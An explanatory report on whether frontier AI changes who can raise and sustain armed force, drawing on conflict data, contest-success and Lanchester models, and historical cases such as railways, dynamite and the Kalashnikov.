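# Whether Frontier AI Changes Who Can Raise and Sustain Armed Force

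## What raising and sustaining an armed force requires

An armed force consists of people and weapons organised to use or threaten violence for a shared purpose. This includes national armies, rebel movements, a drug cartel's gunmen and a battalion that occupies a presidential palace during a coup. Raising a force means gathering the people, money, weapons and organisation it needs to begin fighting. Sustaining it means replacing its losses, paying and supplying it, and adapting its methods for as long as the fighting lasts. Both tasks have usually been expensive and required many people to cooperate, which is part of why governments command most of the world's armed force. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, may change this because it can do some work that used to require trained staff.

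Frontier AI could affect both which actors can use force and who wins when they fight. Which actors can use force depends on the entry threshold, the least money, skill and people an actor needs to field a given kind of force. A technology that lowers this threshold may bring in groups that could not previously fight. Who wins depends partly on the scale advantage, which is how much more fighting power an actor gains by being larger or richer than its opponent. A lower entry threshold does not necessarily help new groups win. A cheap new weapon might draw a dozen of them into a war and still leave the army facing them better off than before, if the army can buy the same weapon by the thousand.

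In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) model the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as the number of attempted attacks multiplied by the share that succeed and the severity of the harm. They judge that skills brought out of war zones are unlikely to increase the number of attempts but likely to increase the share that succeed, whereas AI help with planning would probably increase both. They warn that these judgements cover the direction of the effect, not its size. Success in their model also means only carrying out an attack, which is far short of winning a war.

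### The inputs of a force

In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) wrote that organised rule depends on a staff that obeys and on control of the material goods that physical force requires. A more detailed list is better for asking what AI changes: knowledge and skill, weapons, money and supply, people who obey, command, and now access to capable AI.

Members of an armed force need knowledge and skills, such as how to handle a weapon, treat a wound and stay out of sight. Some of this can be written in a manual, but the rest is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. Kempkey and colleagues argue that war zones spread tacit knowledge in a way that openly available AI cannot, and that fighters have so far carried human skill, not knowledge of AI, from one conflict to another.

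Weapons determine how much harm a force can do and at what distance. Most armed groups outside government fight with simple ones. *ICRC engagement with armed groups in 2025* (Bamber-Zryd, 2025) reports a survey of the field delegations of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that negotiates with all sides in wars. Around 90 per cent of the armed groups that the delegations track use infantry weapons and explosives. About 32 per cent use ground combat vehicles such as tanks, a similar share have missiles or artillery, and 12 per cent use aerial weapons such as drones. Nearly half rely on a single type of weapon.

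An armed force needs money to pay fighters and buy equipment, and a supply system to move food, fuel, ammunition and spare parts to the people who use them. Supply matters more for sustaining a force than for mobilising it, because a force can begin a war with the stocks it has but needs resupply to continue.

An armed force also needs people who will turn up, take risks and do as they are told. Weber thought that people obey partly because they believe the leader has the right to command, and partly out of self-interest, because they want pay, plunder, office and honour and fear losing them. They can still refuse an order, desert or change sides, and every commander has to plan for that. To act as one body, armed people need command. Commanders decide who goes where, send orders down and collect reports from below. A force that loses this ability tends to break into bands that fight separately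 or go home.

Access to capable AI is a new requirement, and an unusual one because it may partly replace the others, by giving advice that once came from an instructor or steering a machine that once needed a pilot. It is listed separately because a supplier may be able to refuse it. Kempkey and colleagues make all their forecasts conditional on smaller states and non-state actors obtaining AI systems capable enough to matter, and they decline to predict when that will happen.

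### Four levels of violence

How much of each input an actor needs depends on its goal. A single attack requires a few people, some weapons and a plan that works once. A campaign requires replacements for captured members, a continuing income, and new methods when the old ones stop working. Holding territory means defending a known place against the army that comes to retake it. Governing that territory also requires administrators to run courts, collect taxes and provide services.

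The Oklahoma City bombing shows how much the levels differ. In April 1995 Timothy McVeigh, with one principal accomplice, destroyed a federal office building and killed 168 people. A state trooper arrested him about ninety minutes later. He had no organisation that could have carried out a second attack, and he could never have kept the United States government out of a single street. Evidence that AI would have made his attack easier would therefore not show whether AI helps a rebel movement hold a province.

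Many organised groups also do not hold territory. Of the more than 380 armed groups in the ICRC survey, Bamber-Zryd counts 92 that fully control territory and 138 that contest it, which leaves roughly 150 that do neither. Some 328 groups provide a public service, impose security or collect taxes, so about a hundred must do some governing without controlling or contesting territory. Most of this governing is basic. Two thirds of groups impose or provide security and half extract taxes, but only 15 per cent offer healthcare, 13 per cent education and 4 per cent legal documents. The more complex services usually come from groups that have held their territory for a long time.

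### The state and its rivals

Weber defined the state as the community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within its territory. He recognized that private people commit violence in every country, but he held that in a modern state they have a right to use force only so far as the state permits it. A rebel court that tries a murderer and carries out the sentence therefore breaches the monopoly, although an ordinary murder does not.

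By that standard the monopoly is often partial. Bamber-Zryd gives an ICRC estimate that 204 million people live in areas that armed groups control (74 million) or contest (130 million). According to the ICRC's *Navigating Violence*, that total had grown by 30 million since 2021. Mint's *These maps show the gangs and guerrillas ruling more than 200 million* describes gangs fighting over cocaine exports in Ecuador, insurgents and ethnic militias that have driven officials out of entire provinces in the Sahel, and criminal syndicates that run fraud centres from parts of Myanmar and Cambodia. Eighty-one per cent of the groups that control or contest territory have done so for at least four years. The survey is limited to what ICRC staff see in the course of their work, and Bamber-Zryd attributes the fall in its count from over 450 groups in 2024 mainly to changes in method, the ICRC's reduced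 capacity and the merging of some groups.

States remain the largest holders of armed force, though they are very unequal. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research group whose figures most scholars of war use, counts whoever controls the capital as the government, even if that party controls little else. Some governments in its data would hardly pass Weber's test.

A non-state armed group is an organised group that uses violence and is not part of a recognised government's forces. Here the term includes cartels and militias as well as rebels, whereas the ICRC reserves it for the roughly 130 groups that are legally parties to an armed conflict. Many non-state armed groups have a state sponsor, a government that arms, funds or trains them. Sponsors are easy to miss in the statistics because UCDP counts an outside government as a warring party only if it sends regular troops.

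Private military companies sell armed service for a fee, usually to governments. The best known is Russia's Wagner Group, which fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. Unlike other groups, factions inside a state, such as a group of officers or a ruler's inner circle, don't need to raise a force. In a coup, an illegal seizure of state power by people inside the state or close to it, they take over a force that taxpayers have already equipped.

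This report includes AI companies among the actors because they own an input to armed force, although they field no soldiers. Weber described the modern state as forming over a long period in which monarchs took the means of war and administration from the nobles and others who had held them in their own right. A government that rents its most capable AI from a private firm has partly returned to the older arrangement for that one input.

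### Kinds of AI

A frontier model can write, program, translate, analyse images and answer questions across most fields of knowledge. Many developers keep their strongest models on their own servers, where they can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine what the model does. Anyone with adequate computers can then download the model and run it without permission, and the developer cannot take it back.

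In a fight, any of these models can advise a person, guide a weapon or act alone. When AI advises, it answers a question or drafts a plan, and a person then decides whether to act. Researchers measure the value of this advice as uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than without it. When AI guides a weapon, it provides onboard guidance, which is software that navigates or follows a target without a continuous link to an operator, typically after a person has chosen the target. When AI acts alone, it makes each successive decision itself. It may be a software agent that works through a long task on a computer, or a weapon that picks its own targets.

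Diplomats have argued about weapons that pick their own targets for more than a decade. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, describes them as able to select and attack targets "with limited or no human intervention", which could include many weapons that still have an operator. In November 2026, members of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on these weapons. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. According to Khaama Press, around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. No treaty yet deals specifically with such weapons.

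Much of the AI used on the battlefield is not frontier AI. Drones typically recognise vehicles using small neural networks that engineers train on labelled pictures to do that one job. These networks run on a modest chip aboard the drone, need no connection to a server, and cannot explain a manual or write a plan. Engineers built image-recognition programs like these before today's general-purpose models existed.

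Writers on the subject nevertheless often cite evidence about drone software as if it applied to chatbots, or the reverse. A drone's ability to keep following a truck after jamming cuts its video link does not show that a chatbot can train recruits, and a chatbot's high score on a science exam is equally poor evidence about drones. The difference also matters for policy, because the software on an armed group's drones keeps running after a company closes the group's chatbot account. The one connection is that a frontier model can help a programmer write or improve recognition software, in which case the group gains skill.

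### How much fighting there is now

Uppsala University's UCDP counts a state-based conflict when fighting over government or territory, with a government on at least one side, kills at least 25 people in a calendar year, and classes it as a war at 1,000 battle deaths. *UCDP* (2026) records 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, the most since the series began in 1946, and 13 of them were wars. The previous record was 61, in 2024 (Kempkey et al.). Organised violence of all kinds killed roughly a quarter of a million people in 2025. *UCDP* (2026) puts the total at about 244,600, while *Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026), which uses the same data, gives more than 255,000.

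The breakdown of conflicts by type gives little support for the idea that more groups are now able to fight. Conflicts between states rose from four to eight, as Rustad notes, which accounts for the whole increase in conflicts involving at least one state, from 61 to 65. Conflicts between a government and a non-state armed group therefore stood at 57 in both years, unless the new release has revised the total for 2024. Fighting among non-state groups declined slightly, to 75 conflicts and about 14,500 deaths, the lowest toll since 2013. The war between Russia and Ukraine alone caused about 62 per cent of all battle deaths.

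The count could also miss a change in who can fight. UCDP sorts state-based conflicts by what the parties dispute, and it allows only one dispute over the government of each country per year. Ten new rebel groups trying to overthrow the same president would not change the number of conflicts. UCDP also excludes attacks by one or two people who belong to no organised group, such as the Oklahoma City bombing, however many people they kill.

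## When cheaper weapons help the weak, and when they do not

A small model can show separately how a cheaper or better weapon changes the entry threshold and the scale advantage.

### The contest success function

In economics, a contest success function gives each side's chance of winning for any pair of fighting strengths. According to Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, economists of conflict most often use this one:

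p = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

Here p is one side's chance of winning, A is its fighting strength and B is its opponent's. Strength depends on both the number and the quality of people and weapons. The exponent m is the decisiveness parameter, which sets how much a lead in strength matters. A side twice as strong as its opponent wins two times in three when m is 1, and four times in five when m is 2. As m approaches zero, each side's chance of winning approaches one half, and when m is very large the stronger side is almost certain to win.

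In this formula, p depends only on the ratio of the two strengths, so it stays the same if both sides become ten times stronger. The formula gives even a tiny force some chance of winning, so the entry threshold has to be added as a separate number.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a state has 100 units of fighting strength and an armed group has 10. Fielding a raiding force takes 20, so the group cannot field one. A new technology then makes each unit four times as effective for whoever adopts it.

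| Who adopts | State | Group | Group's chance, m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 10 | cannot field a force | cannot field a force | cannot field a force |
| Both | 400 | 40 | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| Only the group | 100 | 40 | 39% | 29% | 14% |
| Only the state | 400 | 10 | cannot field a force | cannot field a force | cannot field a force |

When both sides adopt, the group crosses the threshold, but the state is still ten times as strong. This leads to a war that would not otherwise have happened, and the group will probably lose it. The group does much better when it adopts alone, because the state is then only 2.5 times as strong. That lead lasts only until the state catches up, as Myanmar's army did after rebels had made early use of drones. The group's chance of winning at m = 1 then drops from 29 to 9 per cent, though it can still field a force.

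The example assumes that a raid still takes 20 units after the state has improved its own equipment. It might take more, because better surveillance and faster patrols make raids harder to mount. If the threshold also rose fourfold, to 80, a group with 40 units could still not mount a raid. Whether a cheaper weapon helps a weak group therefore depends on how much force the group now needs against an opponent that has the weapon too.

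Cheaper weapons may also bring several groups into the fight at once. The formula can cover any number of sides if each side's strength, raised to the power m, is added to the denominator. Suppose ten groups of 40 units each fight a state of 400, and one another, for control of the country. The state wins 50 per cent of the time at m = 1, 91 per cent at m = 2 and only 24 per cent at m = 0.5. If the ten groups merged, they would match the state's strength and have an even chance at any value of m. When strength is decisive, division therefore greatly reduces the rebels' chances, and a technology that produces many small groups may help the government.

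The claim that equal improvement leaves the odds unchanged depends on the ratio form. Jack Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* compares it with a form in which the difference between the two strengths sets the odds. Suppose such a formula gives the group the same 1 in 11 chance when the strengths are 100 and 10. Quadrupling both widens the gap from 90 units to 360, and the group's chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. Jia and Skaperdas cite one study in which the ratio form fitted seventeenth-century European wars, but they found very little empirical work of this kind, so the ratio form is only a reasonable default.

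### When several armed actors can coexist

Even if several groups can enter a war, one of them may soon absorb or destroy the rest. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asked when this does not happen. He used "anarchy" to mean a system in which participants seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Such a system need not be chaotic. The essay's later reprint as a book chapter includes the examples of gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago and the struggle between states for the world's resources. Each participant divides its effort between producing from the resources it holds and fighting to keep them or gain more.

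Hirshleifer found that such a system lasts only if decisiveness is low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and every participant's income exceeds the minimum it needs to survive. Otherwise the system may give way to a hierarchy, or to a scramble in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them.

A simplified version of the model shows why decisiveness matters so much. Suppose two sides hold 60 and 40 per cent of a country's resources, spend the same fraction on fighting, and divide everything again after each round in proportion to p. At m = 2 the larger side's share rises to 69 per cent, then 84, then 96. At m = 1 it stays at 60. At m = 0.5 it falls to 55 and then to about 52, so the sides move towards equality. Hirshleifer (2000) argues more generally in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* that success leads to further success, which makes a single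 dominant power likely unless decisiveness is fairly low.

The income condition matters because a group that fights well enough to survive may still disappear if it cannot feed and pay its members. A technology that cuts the cost of running a force could therefore help more groups survive without making any of them better at fighting.

Hirshleifer treated each side as a single actor. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) describes the breakdown in Hirshleifer's model as abrupt once m exceeds one, then accounts for each group member's preference to leave the fighting to the others (the collective action problem). Several groups can then coexist even when m is above one and income requirements are strict, although the balance becomes gradually easier to upset. Every real armed group has to persuade its members to take risks, so Hirshleifer's cut-off is probably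 too sharp.

Ewerhart's *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* finds that the difference form can produce peace, submission, insurgency or war, depending on the circumstances. In this analysis, advances in weaponry often push the parties into conflict and less often resolve one.

### Lanchester's square law

The contest success function does not describe the fighting itself. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, did so in 1916 with a pair of equations. Each side loses weapons at a rate equal to the number of enemy weapons multiplied by the effectiveness of each. If A and B are the numbers of weapons and a and b their effectiveness, then

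dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

The quantity aA² − bB² therefore stays constant throughout the fight. The side with the larger product of effectiveness and the square of its numbers wins, a result known as Lanchester's square law.

Suppose 1,000 weapons face 500 of equal quality. The larger side destroys all 500 and loses only about 134 of its own, since the number left is the square root of 1,000² − 500², or about 866. The smaller side would need weapons four times as effective to make the fight even. An extra weapon adds to a side's fire and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets, while a better weapon only adds to the fire.

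Under the law, the side that can field more weapons at once has the advantage. If 1,000 weapons meet another 1,000 of equal quality, the two sides destroy each other. If one side's weapons instead arrive in two separate batches of 500, the other side defeats both and has about 707 weapons left. A group that cannot house, move or command its fighters together, and so sends them into battle in small parties, loses much of its strength.

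For the same reason, a fall in price can matter more than a rise in quality. If a group has 10 weapons and a state has 100 of equal quality, the state is 100 times as strong by the square law. If the group's weapons become four times as effective and the state's do not improve, the state's advantage falls to 25 to 1. If the group can afford four times as many weapons of the old kind, the advantage falls to 6.25 to 1. But if the state also buys four times as many, the advantage returns to 100 to 1. Cheap weapons give the group this benefit only if it has the people and supplies to use them together and the state does not expand its own arsenal to match.

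*On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare* (Vandenbroucke, 2024) applies Lanchester's equations to a whole war, adding a steady flow of reinforcements on each side. With few parameters, the model reproduces well the overall pattern of shipping losses in the Pacific War between Japan and the United States and its allies. This supports using the equations for two industrial powers fighting at sea, but it is much weaker evidence for applying them to rebels in a city.

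### When growth favours attack, then defence

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that equal growth in both sides' investment often shifts the balance between them, first toward attackers and later toward defenders. Under the ratio formula, such growth changes nothing.

In one model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at any of several places, and the defender doesn't know which. Only a limited number of troops can operate usefully at each place, and the attacker needs a local advantage, such as two to one, to break through. The defender's best strategy is to spread its troops evenly, while the attacker's is to send as many troops as can operate usefully to as many places as it can. When both forces are small, the defender has few troops at each place, so a concentrated attack gets through. When both are large, the defender has so many troops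 at each place that the attacker cannot fit in enough to overcome them.

The same formula applies to a contest between a state and an armed group. Suppose the state always has ten times the group's force and has to guard 100 places, and the group can use at most one unit of force at each. The group gets 0.8 units of force through when the state has 10 units and the group has 1. That rises to 1.2 with 20 against 2 or 30 against 3, then falls to 0.8 with 40 against 4 and to zero with 50 against 5. If the state had only ten places to guard, it could match the group's whole force at each one, and the group would never break through. The effect of an arms build-up on both sides therefore depends on how much the state has to protect and how thinly its force is spread at the start.

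Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that all the places are alike, that no reinforcements arrive during a battle, and that each side's losses rise in proportion to the other's initial force. The basic pattern held when they relaxed several of their assumptions. But it depends heavily on the defender's ignorance, because a state that learned where an attack was coming could concentrate its troops there. The model also covers only one round of fighting, so it cannot show what happens as both sides replace their losses over years. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the pattern to hold over several rounds but had not explored this in depth.

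They find a similar pattern in the number of software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has missed. Suppose a system has ten flaws and each side finds them at random. If each side finds one, the attacker has on average 0.9 flaws that the defender has missed. If each finds five, the average is 2.5, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. This assumes that no new flaws appear and that the two searches are independent. If AI tools led both sides to the same flaws, the defender would benefit, because it could repair them.

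Defence does not always catch up. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that it does if four conditions hold: a fully defended place can withstand attack, enough spending can fully defend every place, attackers have gaps to exploit until then, and an attack that fails at every place fails overall. Missile defence probably does not meet these conditions, because interceptors sometimes miss and large numbers of them would get in one another's way. If each interceptor stops its target half the time, ten interceptors against ten missiles let five through on average, and a hundred against a hundred let fifty through. Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure about swarms of drones. Defensive drones could hover near a target and take on several attackers in turn, which might eventually close the gaps.

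### How weak actors succeed anyway

All these models describe an open contest of strength that ends when one side wins. Weaker forces often avoid that kind of contest.

A weak group can hide among civilians, whereas Lanchester's equations assume that every weapon can find a target. In the fight between the state's 100 weapons and the group's 10, concealment that cut the state's rate of hits to a hundredth would make the fight even, provided the group could still find the state's forces. When soldiers have to search an area or fire into it blindly, they hit fewer fighters as fewer remain. If the state keeps up a constant effort, each halving of the group takes as long as the one before, so a small remnant is hard to eliminate. Hiding works best for a group that stays small and scattered, but massing is an advantage under the square law. A group that comes out of hiding to hold a town therefore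 gives up much of this protection.

The will to fight can also decide a war before either side runs out of weapons. Vandenbroucke separates military conclusions, in which one side can no longer fight, from political ones, in which one side's losses reach its political limit. Suppose a state with 100 weapons fights a group with 40 of equal quality. If both fight to the end, the state destroys the group and loses about eight weapons. If the state will accept only five losses, it quits while the group still has 25 weapons.

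Data on past battles also suggest that morale and leadership strongly affect who wins. Jia and Skaperdas reproduce estimates that Rotte and Schmidt made from battles fought since 1600. Better leadership raised an attacker's chance of success by about 45 percentage points, and better morale raised it by about 27. Increasing the force ratio by one, for example from 2:1 to 3:1, added about five points. Superior technology had no clear effect. The figures for morale and leadership may be too high because historians scored both after they knew who had won. The estimates also cover only battles between organised armies.

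An outside patron can change each side's strength by supplying weapons. In Vandenbroucke's model, reinforcements can outweigh a poor starting position. Suppose again that the state has 100 weapons and the group has 10, and that each weapon destroys a tenth of an enemy weapon per month. The group eventually wins if its monthly resupply exceeds the state's by more than nine weapons. Few groups could pay for nearly their whole original arsenal again every month, but a foreign government might. The state may have a patron too, and the group would then need the same margin over whatever that patron supplies.

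Finally, a group may only want to survive, collect protection money, or make a province too hard to govern. Jia and Skaperdas describe a version of the formula that allows for draws by adding a constant to the denominator. The constant's share of the denominator is the chance of a draw. With 40 units against 400, m = 1 and a constant of 200, the group wins about 6 per cent of the time but avoids defeat 37.5 per cent of the time. If both sides then double their strength, its chance of winning rises to 7 per cent, but its chance of avoiding defeat falls to 26 per cent, because draws become rarer. Better weapons on both sides could therefore hurt a group that only wants to hold out.

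A group that needs only one success can instead keep trying. If each raid has a 9 per cent chance, ten independent raids give it about a 61 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But to make ten attempts, it has to survive its failures and replace the people and weapons it loses.

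## Earlier technologies that changed who could fight

Writers on AI and war often reason from earlier inventions. Some of these inventions lowered the threshold for fielding a force, some increased the advantage of larger forces, and some changed how many people a force needed.

### Orwell's rule

George Orwell wrote the essay *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945) two months after the bombing of Hiroshima. He proposed that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make tend towards despotism, while a cheap and simple weapon gives ordinary people a chance. He called tanks, battleships and bombing planes tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. He expected exceptions, and added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

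Craftsmen could make the flintlock musket almost anywhere, and Orwell credited it with making the American and French revolutions possible. The later breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could produce it and it was easy to smuggle. Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could therefore fight for their independence. Orwell thought that every development after the rifle had favoured the state over the individual and industrial countries over the rest. By his count, five states could wage large-scale war in 1939 and three could in 1945.

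This account explains well who could fight, but it is less convincing about who wins. Of the peoples on Orwell's list, the Abyssinians beat an Italian army in 1896, but the Boers lost their war in 1902 and the Moroccans of the Rif lost theirs in 1926. The timing also counts against his argument. *International System and Technologies of Rebellion* (Kalyvas and Balcells, 2010) cites research showing that states routinely defeated irregular armies before the Second World War, and that insurgents became more likely to force a draw or win afterwards. The weak therefore did better after the atomic bomb was invented than when the rifle was the cheap weapon of the day. Orwell had feared that the bomb would rob exploited peoples of all power to revolt, yet the United States failed in Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan despite their nuclear arsenals.

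### Taxes and the European state

The American sociologist Charles Tilly gave the fullest account of how costly war favoured large states, in *The Formation of National States in Western Europe* (1975) and *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). To fight a war, a ruler needed soldiers and guns, and had to extract the resources for them from reluctant subjects. That required assessors, collectors and courts, and often a bargain with those who paid. Much of this administration remained after the war, which made it easier for the ruler to raise money for the next one. Rulers who could not keep up lost their lands to stronger rivals. Tilly counted some 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

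Artillery was part of the pressure, because siege guns could break old castle walls and the thick, low fortifications that replaced them were very expensive. A nobleman could still equip a band of armed men, but he could no longer expect to hold a castle against a king. The threshold for holding territory therefore rose far more than the threshold for a raid.

States with money could partly make up for a small population by hiring foreign soldiers. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) cites estimates that foreigners made up half of the Dutch Republic's forces, and more than four fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years' War. Small states with good credit could therefore field armies as large as those of much more populous ones. Tilly thought that states with both ready capital and a large population,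 such as France and England, eventually had the advantage.

Tilly compares many histories over several centuries, which makes it hard to separate the effect of weapons costs from that of growing trade, towns and credit. Rulers who paid for armed force also did not always control it directly. Cronin (2020), in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, points out that seventeenth-century European rulers handed much of their military power to private contractors. Tilly doubted that the pattern would repeat in newer states, because many of them received weapons from foreign patrons and had less need to bargain with taxpayers.

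### Railways and the mass army

Before the railway, supplies limited the size of an army. Soldiers could not carry all the food and ammunition they needed, and armies mostly ate what they found along the way. Napoleon's troops moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Onorato and colleagues argue that railways removed this limit and that the telegraph let generals command the much larger armies that resulted. A country could then put a tenth of its population under arms. In the late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful.

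To test the argument, Onorato and colleagues collected data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Their main sample has 443 country-years, each covering one power in one year of war. They compared each country with itself over time and looked for jumps after three dates: the French Revolution in 1789, the first major military use of railways in 1859, and the arrival of effective cruise missiles around 1970.

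Wartime armies were on average about two million soldiers larger after 1859 than before. The share of the population under arms rose by 2.1 percentage points, more than the eighteenth-century average of 1.6 per cent. After 1970 armies shrank by about 1.2 million soldiers and the share fell by two percentage points. The data showed no significant jump after 1789, although many scholars trace the mass army to the French Revolution's idea of a nation in arms. France's largest revolutionary army, in 1794, was twice the size of its largest army of the 1740s, while its army of 1918 was 6.6 times the size of Napoleon's in 1812.

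The jump in army size after 1859 could have had many causes, so the researchers also measured railways directly. Each additional 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, or 32,000 to 35,000 after adjusting for population, income, literacy, democracy and a trend over time. When they included track and missiles in the analysis, the jump in army size almost disappeared. More than half of the jump in the share of the population under arms remained, however, so railways may not account for all of it.

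Governments that expected war might have built more railways, which would produce the same correlation. Onorato and colleagues give evidence that such governments tended to take over existing railways and seldom built more track than other governments. They also compare Britain's army and navy, since trains can supply only the army. Between 1813 and 1917 the navy grew by a little over 150 per cent and the army by 1,231 per cent. In a wider sample of 60 countries since 1816, the link between track and army size is smaller, at 7,000 to 11,000 soldiers per 1,000 kilometres.

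The finding about missiles is much weaker. It disappears when both world wars are excluded, while the finding about railways mostly holds. Great powers have also fought few wars since 1970. The journal version, *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), reaches the same conclusions.

Railways raised both the entry threshold for a war between great powers and the scale advantage, because governments could now use most of their population and industry in a war. Large industrial states gained most. Railways also increased the need for people. States with longer networks were more likely to have universal conscription, meaning a draft that the rich could not buy their way out of, but they were not more likely to have conscription in general. After France's defeat in 1871, French observers blamed Prussia's better railways, which had brought more troops to the front sooner.

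The case also shows a gap in Orwell's rule. The soldiers on those trains carried the cheap rifle that he considered democratic, but only a state could pay for the track, depots and staff that brought a million troops to a front.

### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

Audrey Kurth Cronin, an American scholar of terrorism, distinguishes closed from open periods of innovation to explain why some inventions reach violent groups and others do not. In a closed period, governments pay for the important weapons, keep them secret and restrict the expertise needed to build them, as they did with nuclear weapons and jet fighters. In an open period, companies develop technologies for sale to the public, and ordinary buyers adapt and combine them in ways their inventors did not foresee. Cronin counts the late nineteenth century, with its radio, aeroplanes and high explosives, as an open period.

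The main historical cases in Cronin's *Power to the People* (2020) are dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for mining and construction. Russian revolutionaries used it against the Tsar's Winter Palace in 1880, and Irish republicans bombed London with it in the same decade. Dynamite let a handful of people do damage that had once required artillery, but it did little for a group that wanted to hold ground, and none of these campaigns defeated an army. Governments also partly countered the bombers through policing, as when London's police set up a special Irish branch in 1883.

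The Kalashnikov, a Soviet assault rifle of the late 1940s, is robust and easy to learn, so recruits need less training before they are of some use. It therefore helped groups that already had recruits, whereas dynamite helped groups with very few. The rifle also fits awkwardly into Cronin's categories of open and closed technology, because a closed technology can become open if its owner chooses to share it. The Soviet government designed the rifle for its army, then gave rifles, and the right to make them, to allied governments. Rebels on several continents got the weapon from those governments' arsenals.

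*Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021) reviews Cronin's book. Deborah Avant lists the traits that Cronin thinks help a technology spread to violent groups, including low cost, ease of use, many possible uses, portability and symbolic appeal. Symbolic appeal matters because an attack is often meant to advertise a cause. Randall Law adds that printed manuals made weapons such as dynamite available to people with no training. He considers the book the best widely available work on terrorism and technology, mainly because it covers more than weapons that spread from armies.

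Avant is less convinced by the theory, because nearly all the listed traits also make a technology useful to peaceful people and so do not by themselves predict violence. She also objects that Cronin assumes states will generally use force well, and so neglects what a bad government can do with the same inventions. She wonders why the book covers dynamite and the Kalashnikov but not other small arms. She calls this a quibble, but it matters more than she suggests, because both weapons spread. A better test would include inventions that had the same traits but that violent groups ignored. Small Wars Journal reports that Cronin's team compiled two databases of innovation in political violence and terrorism for the book. These give it a broader base than the two cases alone, but the choice of main cases still favours her theory.

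Law criticizes Cronin for borrowing a history that divides terrorism into four waves and leaves out the largest terrorist campaign of the nineteenth century. The Ku Klux Klan, other white supremacists and their allies in government waged that campaign for decades after the American Civil War. They hardly needed a new weapon, since they had numbers, local support and officials on their side.

### Patrons and the end of the Cold War

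Rebels still used the Kalashnikov when the Cold War ended, but the way they fought changed. Kalyvas and Balcells studied 147 civil wars that began between 1944 and 2004, each with more than 1,000 deaths. They sorted the wars by the weapons each side used in the first year. In an irregular war, the government has artillery and armour and the rebels have only light weapons, as in Peru and Nepal. In a conventional war, both sides have heavy weapons, as in Bosnia. In a symmetric non-conventional war, neither side uses heavy weapons, as in Congo-Brazzaville in the 1990s, where party militias divided the capital with checkpoints.

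| Type of civil war | Began 1944–1990 | Began 1991–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 67 (66%) | 12 (26%) |
| Conventional | 28 (28%) | 22 (48%) |
| Symmetric non-conventional | 6 (6%) | 12 (26%) |
| Total | 101 | 46 |

Kalyvas and Balcells attribute the change to what the superpowers had supplied. The United States and the Soviet Union strengthened both governments and rebels, and governments stayed stronger. But the rebels gained more, because many had been too weak to fight a war at all. The same thing happens in the worked example above when both sides adopt a technology and only the group crosses a threshold. Kalyvas and Balcells also found in preliminary research that governments were more likely to win irregular wars than other kinds of war, which is consistent with superpower support letting rebels enter wars without giving them good odds of winning.

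Besides weapons, the Soviet Union funded camps and universities that trained activists from many countries and put them in touch with one another. Through Marxist ideas, leaders came to believe that revolution was possible and worth great sacrifice. From the writings of Mao Zedong and Che Guevara, they learned to build a disciplined party, govern territory in the countryside and wear down the government's army. A later article, *Ideology and Revolution in Civil Wars*, likewise argues that revolutionary socialist groups tended to adopt practices that made them fight better. In Kalyvas and Balcells's data, a civil war had an 84 per cent chance of being irregular if the rebels were Marxist and 46 per cent if they were not, with other factors held at their average.

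When the support ended, several of the wars that depended on it ended too, including those in El Salvador and Mozambique. Three Marxist insurgencies that relied mainly on domestic resources, in Cambodia, Peru and Colombia, continued for a time, and the Colombian one was still fighting when the study appeared. In parts of Africa, weak governments lost the aid that had paid for their armies, and poorly armed militias could then challenge them. Where communist federations broke up, rival factions inherited tanks and artillery, and ten of the twelve civil wars in these new states were conventional.

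The collapse of the Soviet Union also put large numbers of cheap weapons on the market, but new irregular wars fell from about 1.4 a year to 0.9. Orwell's rule would have predicted more insurgency. New civil wars of all kinds did rise, from 2.1 a year to 3.3, and cheap rifles may have contributed to the militia wars. But the increase came largely where states had broken up or lost their patrons.

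The study's comparison of the years before and after 1991 does not separate the effect of outside support from everything else that changed at the time, and the available measures of a state's strength are crude. Kalyvas and Balcells also note that radical Islamist groups kept irregular war alive in the Middle East and Central Asia, where beliefs and transnational networks may have partly filled the role that Marxism played earlier. Still, the survival of the self-financed insurgencies is good evidence that outside support mattered.

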